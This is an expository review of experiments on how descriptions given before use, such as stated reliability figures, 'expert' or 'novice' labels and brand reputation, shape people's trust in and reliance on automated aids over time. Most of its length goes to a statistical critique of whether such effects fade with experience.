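# How Long Descriptions of an Automated System Shape Trust and Reliance

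## What users are told before first use, and how its effect is measured

An automated system takes over part of a person's work of gathering information, deciding or acting. Examples include collision warnings in cars, autopilots, programs that mark suspicious luggage scans and chatbots that draft letters. Before people first use such a system, they have usually heard or read that it is good or bad at its job, whether from a manual, an advertisement, a colleague or a trainer, so they begin with an expectation of how well it will perform. Researchers have asked how much these descriptions change people's trust in a system and their use of it, and whether the change lasts once people have watched the system work. They have also asked whether the change makes people better or worse at choosing when to go along with the system.

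Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, had volunteers play a warehouse manager with two jobs: matching incoming packages against a list and dispatching trucks once they were full. An automated system tracked the trucks and displayed a notice when it estimated that one was full. Volunteers could check by holding down a key to look inside the truck, but the package task disappeared from the screen while they looked. Beforehand, one group had heard that the system was a proven, industry-leading product, and another had heard that it was an untested prototype. Both groups used the same software with the same error rate, so any difference in how often they looked inside the trucks came from the description or from chance.

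### Trust, reliance and what separates them

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the user's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Many later researchers adopted this definition. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it, which experimenters can count.

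Alarm research uses "reliance" more narrowly. It calls all use of an alarm without checking it "dependence", and divides this into compliance and reliance. A manager complies with the alarm by sending a truck off because the notice appeared, without looking inside, and relies on it by leaving a truck unchecked because no notice has appeared. The distinction matters because a false alarm (a notice for a half-empty truck) gives people reason to doubt the notices, whereas a miss (no notice for a full one) gives them reason to doubt that no notice means the truck isn't full. The separation is not perfect. Mayer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

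Actual reliability is the share of cases in which the system is right, and perceived reliability is the share in which the user thinks it is right. Calibration is the match between actual reliability and what the user believes or feels. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose an alarm is right in 90 loadings out of 100, and a manager who knows this checks one loading in ten, picked at random. Her belief about the alarm is correct, but on average she will catch only one of its ten errors. Appropriate reliance is harder to achieve, because it requires following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting right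 advice "under-reliance", and they argue that trust scores reveal neither. A simple count of how often people agree with the system doesn't reveal them either, since a high count may include all the system's mistakes.

A description can therefore change one of these things without changing another. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. Those circumstances include workload, the user's confidence in their own skill, and the effort of switching the system on or off. In the warehouse, a manager may distrust the prototype and still not look inside the truck, because looking means giving up packages. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes mismatches in both directions. Some operators reported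 high trust but ran the process by hand, and some people under heavy workload overused a poor system while reporting little trust in it.

The same thing happens with current AI. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Each person first saw a web page that presented the model as better than it was, as worse, or accurately. Before use, people who had seen the flattering page rated the model as more intelligent and more useful than people who had seen the unflattering one. This gap narrowed after use but did not close. The quality of what people produced with the model did not vary with the description. Whether an experimenter found a lasting effect would therefore have depended on whether they measured ratings or finished work.

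### How trust builds up, and where a description enters

Lee and See trace a person's initial trust in a system to experience with similar systems and to indirect sources such as reputation and gossip. A general inclination to trust matters most while the situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship goes on. Johannes Kraus later combined their account with a scheme that sorts trust into layers. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting Three Stages of Trust framework. The first stage is the propensity to trust automation in general, which reflects personality, culture and past dealings with technology. The second is initial learned trust, which a person forms about a particular system from what they know before using it. The third is dynamic learned trust, which develops during use as the person compares what they expected with what the system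 does.

A description enters at the second stage, and its effect at the third depends on two opposing processes in the framework. New information changes trust more the further it departs from what the user already expects. An error should therefore reduce trust in the "proven" alarm more than in the prototype, and a correct notice should raise trust in the prototype more, so the two groups' levels of trust should converge with experience. But users' current beliefs also influence how they interpret the system's output. If the prototype group attributes a correct notice to luck, the difference between the groups may persist however long they use the system. The framework does not specify the relative strength of these two processes, which is the main source of disagreement over how long a description's effect lasts.

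Miller and colleagues tested the sequence on 28 people whom a household robot approached twice. Trust before the first approach correlated strongly with trust after it (0.79) and after the second (0.72). The correlation with general propensity to trust fell from 0.40 after the first approach to 0.20 after the second. These results fit the proposed sequence, in which first impressions carry over into early use. But they are weak evidence about descriptions, because the experimenters did not set out to give some people a better account of the robot than others, and people who answer the same questionnaire three times in one session tend to give similar answers each time.

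### The forms a description takes

The most direct description is a figure, such as a statement that the system is right 90% of the time. Experimenters often supply one, or at least call the system reliable or unreliable. A label is even simpler. In a luggage-screening experiment that Mayer and colleagues describe, Madhavan and Wiegmann called an aid an "expert" for some participants and a "novice" for others, and changed nothing else about it.

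Product and company names affect trust less directly, through what people associate with them. The web page in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues gave a model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff date, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, alongside those of related models. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine fully self-driving cars from nine well-known makers. Trust in the maker was closely associated with trust in the imagined car (a standardised coefficient of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). But this was a survey about a product nobody had used, and people associate a car brand with years of driving and repair bills as well as advertising. Cui and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Forster and colleagues in which reliability information raised trust but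 brand reputation had no effect. *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, by Kraus, Forster and colleagues, compared the two kinds of information by introducing 519 people to a partly self-driving car, varying both its reliability and its maker's reputation, and measuring trust three times.

A description can also list faults. A third group in the warehouse was told that the alarm was very reliable but could make mistakes, and the experimenters explained false alarms and misses by comparison with a smoke alarm. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) wrote five introductions to an AI system that classifies skin lesions, with different examples and disclosed limitations. They then had 418 people in Britain judge 15 cases with the system. This design separates what an introduction led people to expect from what they later saw.

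Users who are told nothing about a system's faults still have expectations of it. Before describing any particular system, Mayer and colleagues asked students how often automated systems in general work as intended, and the average answer was close to 89%. Some students were thinking of cash machines and car navigation, and Mayer and colleagues suspect that people apply their experience of such simple, robust devices to complex systems they have never seen.

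### What one pair of descriptions did to expectations

The two warehouse descriptions differed on four points. In paraphrase:

| | Low description | High description |
|---|---|---|
| Company history | In the field since 2000; proposed a first system in 2001 and a "smart" one in 2004 | In the field since 1975; released a first system in 1985 and a "smart" one in 1997 |
| Technology | The company's first prototype | The company's latest, groundbreaking model |
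| Testing | Not yet begun; the designers do not know how it will compare with the industry standard | Tests show that it sets the industry standard |
| Expected performance | A low level, with some errors | A high level, with no errors |

Both versions shared the rest of the text, including a line about advanced algorithms that adjust to conditions in the warehouse. Neither contained a percentage or a description of the kinds of error that might occur. Mayer and colleagues call the manipulation subtle. That is fair for the difference between "proposed" and "released", but hardly for the last row, which gives the reader a forecast.

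Their first study measured only how such descriptions affect expectations, so nobody operated the system. Fifty-three students aged 18 to 22 estimated how often automated systems in general perform as intended. About ten minutes later, they followed along as an experimenter read out one of two descriptions of a warehouse system, written to vary the same four points, and then estimated how well that system would perform. The average estimate rose from 90% to 95% among the 26 students who heard the high description and fell from 87% to 72% among the 27 who heard the low one. The groups' estimates had not differed reliably at the start but ended 24 points apart.

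The low description moved people's answers about three times as far as the high one, partly because an average of 90% leaves little room above it. The spread of the answers may matter more for later experiments. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average, was about 4 points after the high description and about 20 after the low one. "No errors" points to one end of the scale, whereas "a low level with some errors" could mean 85% to one reader and 50% to another. A "low expectation" group is thus a mixture of mild and severe doubters, which its average doesn't show.

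Two things weaken the result. The first estimate was about automation in general and the second was about a particular warehouse system, so some of the change within each group may come from the switch of subject. This does not affect the gap between the groups, because both made the same switch. Also, students who have just heard that a system will perform at a low level may give a low number because the experimenter seems to expect one. But the high group's average was 5 points below the perfect performance the description promised, so the students did not simply repeat what they heard.

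### What counts as a lasting effect

To find out whether a description's effect lasts, an experimenter gives groups different accounts of the same system and tracks the gap in their trust over trials, days or weeks. Following one group is not enough, because trust also changes for other reasons. In the robot study, it rose from 5.1 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale over two uneventful approaches. If two groups both gain half a point this way, the effect of the description is unchanged. A gap can close because the more trusting group loses trust or because the less trusting group gains it, and the size of the gap alone is not enough to tell which happened. Experimenters also need to state the time span, because a gap that lasts through forty truckloads may be gone by the following week.

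The most common mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". In the second 20-minute block of the longer warehouse experiment, younger adults complied with 62% of the alarms if they had heard the high description and 47% if they had heard the low one. The test across all three description groups gave a p-value of 0.22. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five, and Mayer and colleagues concluded that the effect had disappeared. But with 20 people in each group, and compliance varying between individuals by about 30 points, the observed 15-point gap is consistent with anything from a slight reversal to a true gap of about 35 points.

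With the same figures, the standard error of the difference between two groups (its typical error from chance alone) is 30 × √(2/20), or about 9.5 points. Such an experiment has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true gap is about 2.8 times that, or 27 points. Detecting a 10-point gap as reliably would take around 140 people per group. Miller and colleagues were similarly limited by their sample of 28, in which only correlations of 0.40 or more reached significance. They found no link between trust in the robot and how close people let it come, but warned that a sample of that size could miss moderate effects.

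To show that a gap has closed, the experimenter decides beforehand on the smallest gap that would matter in practice, say 5 points of compliance, and then gathers enough data to rule out anything larger in either direction. Without such a test, a gap that shrinks steadily across sessions is better evidence of closing than a single nonsignificant comparison.

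## The case that experience replaces the description

A warehouse manager who has never used the truck alarm knows little about it beyond what she has been told. After forty loadings, she has watched it do this job and seen it be both right and wrong. If a description stands in for evidence she doesn't yet have, it should matter most at the start and less with every truck. Two managers who heard opposite accounts of the same alarm would treat it very differently at first but end up using it in much the same way, because they have watched the same performance.

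A manufacturer's claims are general, and it has a product to sell, whereas the manager sees how the alarm performs on her own loading dock and has to deal with its mistakes. People's trust can also follow performance quite closely. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes an experiment by Lee and Moray in which volunteers ran a simulated juice-pasteurising plant for sixty trials while one of its pumps periodically malfunctioned. Their trust dropped in proportion to the size of the fault, and after severe faults it took time to recover.

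Experience with a system also creates expectations. In a failure-detection experiment by Chappell, cited by Mayer and colleagues, people who had practised with a faultless system the day before were less likely than other participants to notice the first failures of a version that was right 90% of the time.

This position holds that what users heard beforehand stops making a difference and that something they have observed takes its place, whether or not they end up with an accurate picture of the system. In an extreme version, which Mayer and colleagues had encountered as an anecdotal suggestion, the effect of a description lasts only until the system's first error. Models of learning generally predict a slower change, in which each observed case slightly weakens the initial belief.

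### Thirty minutes on a simulated tractor

Mayer and colleagues first tested how long the effect lasts with a simulated tractor, using a collision-avoidance task from Sanchez's *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (2006). Students used the arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside a box while an automated system monitored the cornfield for obstacles. When the system detected one, it displayed a warning, and the student pressed a key to steer around it. Students could hold down the space bar to view the field, but the arrow keys stopped working while they looked. They lost acres of crop for collisions, needless manoeuvres and poor control of the square. Each session had 120 events of 15 seconds each, and the system got 12 wrong. The errors were misses for some students and false alarms for the others, except that each session ended with one error of the opposite kind.

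Beforehand, each student heard one of three descriptions of the system. The high and low descriptions were similar to those used in the warehouse. The "standard" one called the system highly reliable but explained the two kinds of error it could make. The students then estimated how often the system would detect objects correctly, and their estimates averaged 86% after the high description, 77% after the standard one and 59% after the low one.

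Over the half hour, the high group checked the field about 2 times on average, the low group about 31 times and the standard group about 33 times. Mayer and colleagues' event-by-event plot shows that people depended on the system less just after an error and then more again, but the groups differed throughout. On this evidence, a description still affects reliance after twelve failures.

This evidence is very thin, though. Mayer and colleagues lost seven students' data to simulator failures, all in the false-alarm condition. They then excluded two more students who had checked the field far more often than anyone else. That left 13 people, with five in the high group, five in the low group and three in the standard group. One of the two excluded students had heard the high description. The five who remained in that group made 11 checks in total, an average of about 2. If the excluded student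 had made 200 checks, for example, including that student would have raised the average to about 35.

The exclusion rule was also loose. It excluded anyone more than one standard deviation from the mean, which is about a third of people in a bell-shaped distribution. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that the two students might have looked ordinary in a larger sample, and they treat the whole study as preliminary.

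### Eighty minutes in the warehouse

The larger, longer warehouse experiment tested sixty younger adults, who averaged about 21 years old, and sixty older adults, who averaged about 71. Each person handled 160 truck loadings in four blocks of roughly 20 minutes. Twenty people in each age group heard each description. Half of them worked with an alarm whose only errors were false alarms, and half with one whose only errors were misses. The alarm was right 90% of the time in the first three blocks, or about four errors per block. In the fourth block its reliability fell to 60%, and nobody warned the participants.

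The scoring gave people a reason to check the trucks. Dispatching a full truck on time earned 100 points, and dispatching one early or overloaded lost 200. Someone who followed a 90% reliable alarm without looking would average 70 points a truck (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200), while someone who always looked could earn 100. Younger adults earned 10 points for each correctly matched package, so looking inside a truck raised their score if they gave up fewer than three matches to do it. At 60% reliability, following the alarm alone would lose an average of 20 points a truck.

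In Block 1, younger adults who had heard the high description depended on the alarm in 58% of loadings, against 40.5% after the low description and 35% after the standard one. The high group differed significantly from both other groups. As in the tractor study, each group's dependence stayed fairly flat through the block, so the groups did not converge after the first few errors. From Block 2 onward, the description had no significant effect on compliance (acting on a notice without looking) or on reliance in the narrow sense (not looking while there was no notice). Mayer and colleagues concluded that the effect had worn off and that it may not last beyond 20 to 30 minutes.

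Over the same period, the kind of error the alarm made had a growing effect on how younger adults treated its notices.

| Younger adults' compliance | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm that made only false alarms | 47% | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| Alarm that made only misses | 68% | 70% | 72% | 79% |
| Difference in points | 21 | 31 | 37 | 45 |

This is the experiment's best evidence that experience replaces the description. Nobody had told the participants which kind of error their alarm would make, so they could only have learned it by using the alarm. The difference more than doubled over 80 minutes, and its direction made sense, since every notice was correct when the alarm made only misses. Older adults showed the same pattern; their difference grew from 23 points in Block 1 to 39 in Block 3.

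However, people learned unevenly. Someone whose alarm sometimes fails to announce a full truck should look inside more often when there is no notice, but the type of error made no significant difference to reliance in any block, for either age group. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people learned from notices but not from silence. Sanchez had found that people adjusted better on the tractor task. According to Mayer and colleagues, people in that task whose system made only misses almost never relied on its silence.

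Behaviour also did not follow the fall in reliability. When false alarms became four times as common in Block 4, younger adults' compliance with that alarm went from 35% to 34%. They may already have settled into checking most notices, but compliance should still have fallen further if they were matching their behaviour to the alarm's current record, because acting on it without checking now lost points.

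### How large the remaining gap could be

The growing effect of error type shows that people learned something about the alarm, but the description could still have influenced them at the same time. Mayer and colleagues infer that the description's influence ended from the nonsignificant tests in the later blocks, which are weak evidence with only 20 people per group.

The exact figures for younger adults' compliance in Block 2, where the gap was 15.5 points, show how weak. The standard deviations were 33.6 after the high description and 30.0 after the low one, which gives:

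Standard error = √(33.6²/20 + 30.0²/20) ≈ 10.1 points

95% interval = 15.5 ± 2.02 × 10.1 ≈ −5 to 36 points

The multiplier of 2.02 is the usual one for two groups of 20. The same sum for the other blocks gives:

| Younger adults | High description | Low description | Gap | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, dependence | 58.0% | 40.5% | 17.5 | 2 to 33 |
| Block 2, compliance | 62.1% | 46.6% | 15.5 | −5 to 36 |
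| Block 3, compliance | 58.0% | 47.5% | 10.5 | −11 to 32 |

These intervals are rough because they ignore the split by error type. Accounting for it, as Mayer and colleagues' test did, narrows the Block 2 interval to about −2 to 33, which changes little. In Blocks 2 and 3, the true gap could be zero or larger than the gap that was significant in Block 1, so we can't tell from these data whether the description had stopped mattering or still mattered as much as ever.

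The table mixes two measures because Mayer and colleagues analysed overall dependence only in Block 1, and their compliance figures for that block are unreliable. The averages they print for the high and low groups differ by 9 points, but the accompanying test gives a difference of 15.75. The printed averages also cannot all be right, because their mean is 38% across the three description groups and 58% across the two error groups, although both sets cover the same 60 people. If 15.75 is correct, the gap in compliance hardly changed between Block 1 and Block 2.

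Mayer and colleagues tested the gap in each block separately. It would have been better to test whether the gap shrank from one block to the next, because a significant gap in one block and a nonsignificant gap in the next are not evidence of a change when the two gaps are about the same size.

The Block 2 gap is about half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. The number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, at the usual 5% threshold, is approximately:

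n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

A small correction for estimating the spread from the sample brings the required number to 64 per group. With 20 per group, the chance of detecting the effect is about one in three. An experiment of this size would therefore usually miss an effect as large as the one Mayer and colleagues recorded in the block where they reported that it had disappeared.

The estimated gap does shrink, from 15.5 points in Block 2 to 10.5 in Block 3, which fits the position, but a change of five points could easily be chance. A quick fade is also hard to square with the tractor result, where the gap seemed to last through 120 events and 12 errors. It isn't obvious why 40 truckloads and four errors should have erased it in the warehouse. Either the tractor result was a chance finding from a small sample, which is quite possible, or the warehouse gap lasted longer than the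 tests could detect.

### Older adults, and people who heard about errors

Among older adults, the high group depended on the alarm only 5 points more than the low group in Block 1, and the two groups' behaviour had begun to converge by the end of that block. Mayer and colleagues infer that older adults are less susceptible to such descriptions. They may be right, but they analysed the two ages separately and did not test whether the effect differed between them. Older adults also depended on the alarm much more than younger adults did: 64% of the time when it made false alarms and 83% when it made misses, against 40% and 49%. Because they already depended on it so often, the high description had less room to increase their use of it.

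The standard description had a different effect. Older adults who had heard it complied with 62% of notices in Block 1, 60% in Block 2 and 58% in Block 3, while compliance in the high and low groups was 16 to 20 points higher in every block. None of these differences was significant (p = 0.09, 0.12 and 0.14), and the earlier caution about small groups applies here too. But the difference showed no sign of fading over an hour, and comparing only the "good" and "bad" descriptions would miss it.

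Younger adults in the standard group gave answers on the expectation questionnaire as favourable as the high group's, yet they depended on the alarm least of all in Block 1. The tractor experiment had produced the same mismatch. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people who know what a miss and a false alarm look like notice and remember errors better, and so come to underestimate the system. A simpler possibility is that people take an explanation of how an alarm fails as advice to check it, however reliable they expect it to be. In either case, people's expectations of a system are not enough to predict how much they will depend on it.

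By Block 2, the younger standard group complied with 55% of notices, a rate between those of the other two groups, so any dampening effect had weakened. Warning people that a system is imperfect may also make its later errors less of a shock. Mayer and colleagues cite an experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu in which pilots who knew their system was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less after it made errors than pilots who had not been told.

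### "Expert" aids and the expectation of perfection

The effect of the description faded more clearly in Madhavan and Wiegmann's 2007 luggage-screening experiment. Participants looked for contraband in 200 X-ray images with advice that was right either 70% or 90% of the time. The advice came from either an automated aid or a human, labelled "expert" or "novice". Spain reports that people with the 70% reliable automated aid at first complied more with the "expert" than the "novice". The difference faded as they learned how accurate the aid was on this task, and by the end they complied more with the "novice".

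Mayer and colleagues report that the label made no difference to compliance or reliance with the 90% reliable aid. This conflicts with their own Block 1 result for a 90% reliable alarm. They suggest that luggage screening was a single, fairly simple task that left people free to notice how good the aid was, whereas warehouse managers were too busy to keep track and relied on what they had heard. This fits well with the idea that a description stands in for evidence, since its effect should last longer where evidence is harder to collect. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody varied the workload to test it.

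If experience simply replaced the label, the two groups should have ended up level at 70%. Instead the order reversed. The "expert" finished behind the "novice", and people also judged it less reliable despite the same record, so the label must still have been affecting how they took the errors. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005), a thesis that used a luggage task and the same labels, reports in its abstract that errors by "expert" automation led to a significant drop in compliance and reliance relative to "expert" humans.

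The usual explanation is the perfect automation schema, Dzindolet and colleagues' term for the expectation that automation will perform perfectly or nearly so. Errors stand out against this expectation and are easy to remember, so people underestimate the system and may stop using it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers the same schema as a possible reason people often underestimate good but imperfect aids. The schema would also explain how experience replaces a favourable description. Praise sets a standard that the system soon fails to meet, so the favoured group's trust falls fast.

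The mechanism has gaps. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that splits the schema into two beliefs: that automation performs very well, and that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two beliefs were only weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted a loss of trust after errors. A flattering description plainly raises expectations of good performance, but whether it also makes people think in all-or-none terms is much less clear. In Mayer and colleagues' study, younger adults who were told to expect no errors still kept depending on the alarm through the errors of Block 1. The schema also explains only why people lose trust in a system they admired. Mayer and colleagues steered their low group away from expecting perfection, so if that group came to use the alarm more, something else must explain it.

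Spain's own experiment measured trust before and after use. Eighty students searched blurred radar images for military targets with an automated aid. Some read that a leading military research firm had built the aid and that the armed forces were already using it (the "expert" description). Others read that it came from a small technical college and that its algorithms were relatively ineffective (the "novice" description). Before the task, trust averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale for the "expert" and 3.6 for the "novice". In the questionnaires after each half of the task, it averaged 3.3 for the "expert" and 2.8 for the "novice". Trust fell more in the "expert" group, so the gap shrank from 1.2 points to about 0.5.

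That is most of what the position predicts, but the remaining half-point difference was still statistically significant after an hour and 192 images. Over the whole task, people also complied with the "expert" 58% of the time and the "novice" 52%. Spain had predicted that compliance with the "expert" would fall faster as its errors mounted, but the test of that prediction found no significant effect.

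Trust and behaviour did not follow the same pattern in a later luggage experiment. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had 40 students screen 400 images with an aid that was right 70% of the time in one half of the session and 90% in the other. Half the students had read how the aid worked and that it was new and its credibility not yet established. The rest knew only that they would have an automated aid. When the aid was 70% reliable, informed students accepted its "no knife" verdicts 74% of the time, against 63% for the others. When it was 90% reliable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Good performance seems to have made the description unnecessary as far as behaviour went.

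Reported trust did not show the same pattern. After 200 images, it averaged 6.9 among informed students and 5.6 among the rest, with no sign that the gap depended on the aid's reliability. The background information made at least as much difference to trust as the 20 points of reliability did (6.7 against 5.8). The experiment shows that a description can still affect how much people say they trust a system after it has stopped affecting how they use it. Because it compared some information with none, it cannot show how long a favourable description outlasts an unfavourable one.

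### What users can observe

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Vaughan and Wallach varied both the stated accuracy of a machine-learning model and the accuracy people saw for themselves. Such a model learns from past examples to make predictions about new ones, and its developers usually report how often it was right on a set of test cases. The researchers measured trust by questionnaire and by how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on how accurate the model turned out to be in use.

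*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises a similar experiment that added a third factor, the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence had little effect on trust, while stated and observed accuracy each had a more substantial effect. So experience matters a good deal in these experiments, but it doesn't entirely replace the stated accuracy.

A few experiences with a system arguably shouldn't replace a measurement of its accuracy. Someone who watches a 90% accurate model make 20 predictions might easily see it get 17 right, or all 20. A figure from thousands of test cases is better evidence, provided the cases resemble the user's own. The argument that descriptions only stand in for experience is stronger when the description is vague praise, such as a claim that a product is the industry leader, than when it is a measured accuracy.

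People's own observations can also mislead them. Sanchez found that participants rated a system as less reliable the more recently it had made its errors. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to correct a simulated system that located objects in images. They led some participants to believe that the system was learning from the corrections, although its accuracy never changed. This belief had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, so the description did little once people were working with the system. But participants in every condition thought the system was getting less accurate over time. When Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the design with a system that sorted texts by topic, participants thought it was getting more accurate, which was also wrong.

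How much experience replaces the description also depends on whether users can recognise an error. In Spain's radar task, the "expert" label had its clearest effect on the most heavily blurred images, where people could see little for themselves. When the aid gave a 50% chance of a target, one was present half the time, but people with the "expert" aid reported one in 64% of those images.

Spain also describes an experiment by Dijkstra in which participants decided the sentence in three law cases. They had an attorney's notes, which always contained the correct answer, and advice from an "expert" computer system, which was always wrong. They followed the computer too often. Dijkstra had no "novice" version for comparison, so it is unknown how much of this the label caused. But people who do not recognise bad advice can work through case after case without gathering any evidence against the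 description they were given.

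## The case that low expectations last

A manager who hears that the truck alarm is excellent has a reason to think less of it when it fails, but it is less clear what would change the mind of a manager who hears that it is poor. The second manager expects errors, so each one fits what she already believes. Correct notices don't plainly contradict her either, because even a poor alarm is often right. The first manager might revise her opinion within a day while the second holds on to hers for a week, even though both watch the same alarm make the same mistakes.

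Both sides agree that experience with the system replaces any praise people heard about it. They disagree about people who start with low expectations. If experience replaces those expectations too, these people's opinion of the system should rise until it matches everyone else's. If low expectations last, the two groups converge mostly because people who started with high expectations lower their opinion, and some of the gap between the groups remains.

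In Spain's radar experiment, trust in both aids fell, but trust in the "novice" fell less than trust in the "expert". A trust score has no correct value, so the experiment can't show whether the "novice" group ended up trusting the aid too little or the "expert" group still trusted it too much. Perceived reliability is a better test because researchers can compare it with the aid's actual reliability.

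### Four days with a 75% reliable aid

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, compared three groups of people who did two tasks at once with the help of automation that was right 75% of the time. One group was told that it was 90% reliable, another was told 60%, and the third was told the true figure. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once over two days and once over four, and measured expectations, perceived reliability, compliance, reliance and task performance.

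Stating a percentage is a common way to introduce a system, and it suits this question better than the vaguer warehouse descriptions did, because both false statements were wrong by exactly 15 points. If people believed what they heard, the two groups started equally far from the truth. The expectations they gave before using the system at least matched the figures.

The low group perceived the system as less reliable than its actual 75% throughout both experiments. The high group's perceived reliability did not differ from 75% after the first day of either experiment. Barg-Walkow and Rogers concluded that an artificially low statement of reliability has a long-lasting effect on how people perceive a system's performance.

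Use of the automation, however, generally stayed the same or increased with experience, and it differed little between the groups. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the warehouse study, in which Mayer and colleagues measured what people did and could no longer detect an effect after the first 20 minutes. A low opinion can evidently last for days without much effect on behaviour.

The similar use is still surprising because the low group had heard a figure of 60%. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time may leave people worse off than no aid at all. But the same article notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save effort for other work, and these participants had a second task. The study also reported "few differences" rather than none, so the conclusion that false statements do not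 appear to affect use needs the same caution as the nonsignificant results from the warehouse.

### Two errors that could cancel out

The claim that only the low statement had a lasting effect depends on comparing each group's estimates with the true figure of 75%. This comparison could mislead if people tend to underestimate imperfect automation whatever they have heard about it. If the 90% statement still raised the high group's estimates while this tendency lowered them, the two effects could cancel out and make the group look accurate.

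The invented figures below show two ways to arrive at the same result.

| Statement people heard | Perceived reliability if only the low statement lasts | Perceived reliability if both statements last and everyone underestimates by 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, praise and criticism have equally lasting effects of 4 points each. The high and low groups' figures are the same in both columns, and only the figure for the group told the truth differs. The abstract of Barg-Walkow and Rogers compares the high and low groups with the actual reliability but gives no figure for the group told the truth, and the pattern it reports fits either column.

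*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a common tendency to underestimate imperfect aids, so the second column is plausible. If the participants who heard 75% also underestimated the system, the low group should be compared with those participants' estimate rather than with the true figure. The lasting effect of the low statement would then be smaller than it looks, and the 90% statement would also have had a lasting effect.

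Separate significance tests are also a problem here, as they were in the warehouse study. Suppose the low group's average was 7 points below the true figure and the high group's was 4 points above it, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The first gap would be significant and the second would not. But the gaps would differ by only 3 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, which is no evidence that one statement had a more lasting effect than the other. The same pattern appeared in both experiments, however, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single result.

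### Why a bad reputation might outlast a good one

Part of the asymmetry could arise without any bias, because the same experience can be stronger evidence against a reliability figure that is too high than against one that is equally too low. A 75% reliable aid makes about 25 errors in 100 cases. A 90% reliable aid would make about 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so 25 is five standard deviations too many. A 60% reliable aid would make about 40, with a standard deviation of roughly 5, so 25 is only three standard deviations too few.

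A more exact comparison uses the probability that each figure gives to a success or a failure. The average evidence per case in favour of 75%, on a logarithmic scale, is:

Against 90%: 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.90) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.092

Against 60%: 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.40) ≈ 0.050

Evidence against the 90% figure therefore builds up nearly twice as fast. But after 100 typical cases, the odds of 75% over 60% would still have risen about 150-fold, and the odds of 75% over 90% about 10,000-fold. Anyone who kept a careful count would have given up both false figures fairly soon. The difference in evidence can explain why the low group might take longer to correct its opinion, but it hardly explains an error that lasts four days, unless people track an aid's record very loosely.

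Another possible explanation is that people give more weight to failures than to successes. Someone who counts each failure twice would perceive a 75% reliable aid as 60% reliable. This would explain why praise wears off quickly and why people underestimate aids in general. It doesn't explain why the low group ended up below the high group, because both saw an aid that failed equally often. If everyone overweights failures in the same way and the starting figure eventually stops mattering, all the groups should end up at the same level. A lasting difference requires the starting figure to keep some influence, which leads back to the right-hand column of the table.

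Low expectations could also make people notice or remember failures more. That would predict a difference between the groups, but it conflicts with the perfect automation schema, which holds that errors stand out most to people who expect none. In Madhavan and Wiegmann's luggage experiment, the "expert" aid ended up with a worse reputation than the equally accurate "novice". The group that heard 90% showed no such effect. Perhaps this is because "90% reliable" already allows for one error in ten, whereas "expert" doesn't imply a specific error rate, but this is a guess about two quite different tasks.

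Researchers could test this explanation by asking people how many errors they saw, as well as how reliable they think the system is. If the low group recalls more errors than the others, its expectations have probably affected what it noticed or remembered. If it recalls the same number but still gives a lower percentage, people may be starting from the 60% they heard and adjusting too little when asked for a figure. This effect could last for days in questionnaires but have very little effect on how people use the system. But it should also keep the high group's estimates too high, unless a general tendency to underestimate reliability hides it.

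The most practically important explanation may be that distrustful users gather less evidence. A driver who has heard that a lane-keeping system is poor may never switch it on, and so never see it work well. Drivers who believe praise for the system will use it and find out where it fails. A false bad reputation would therefore tend to last longer than false praise.

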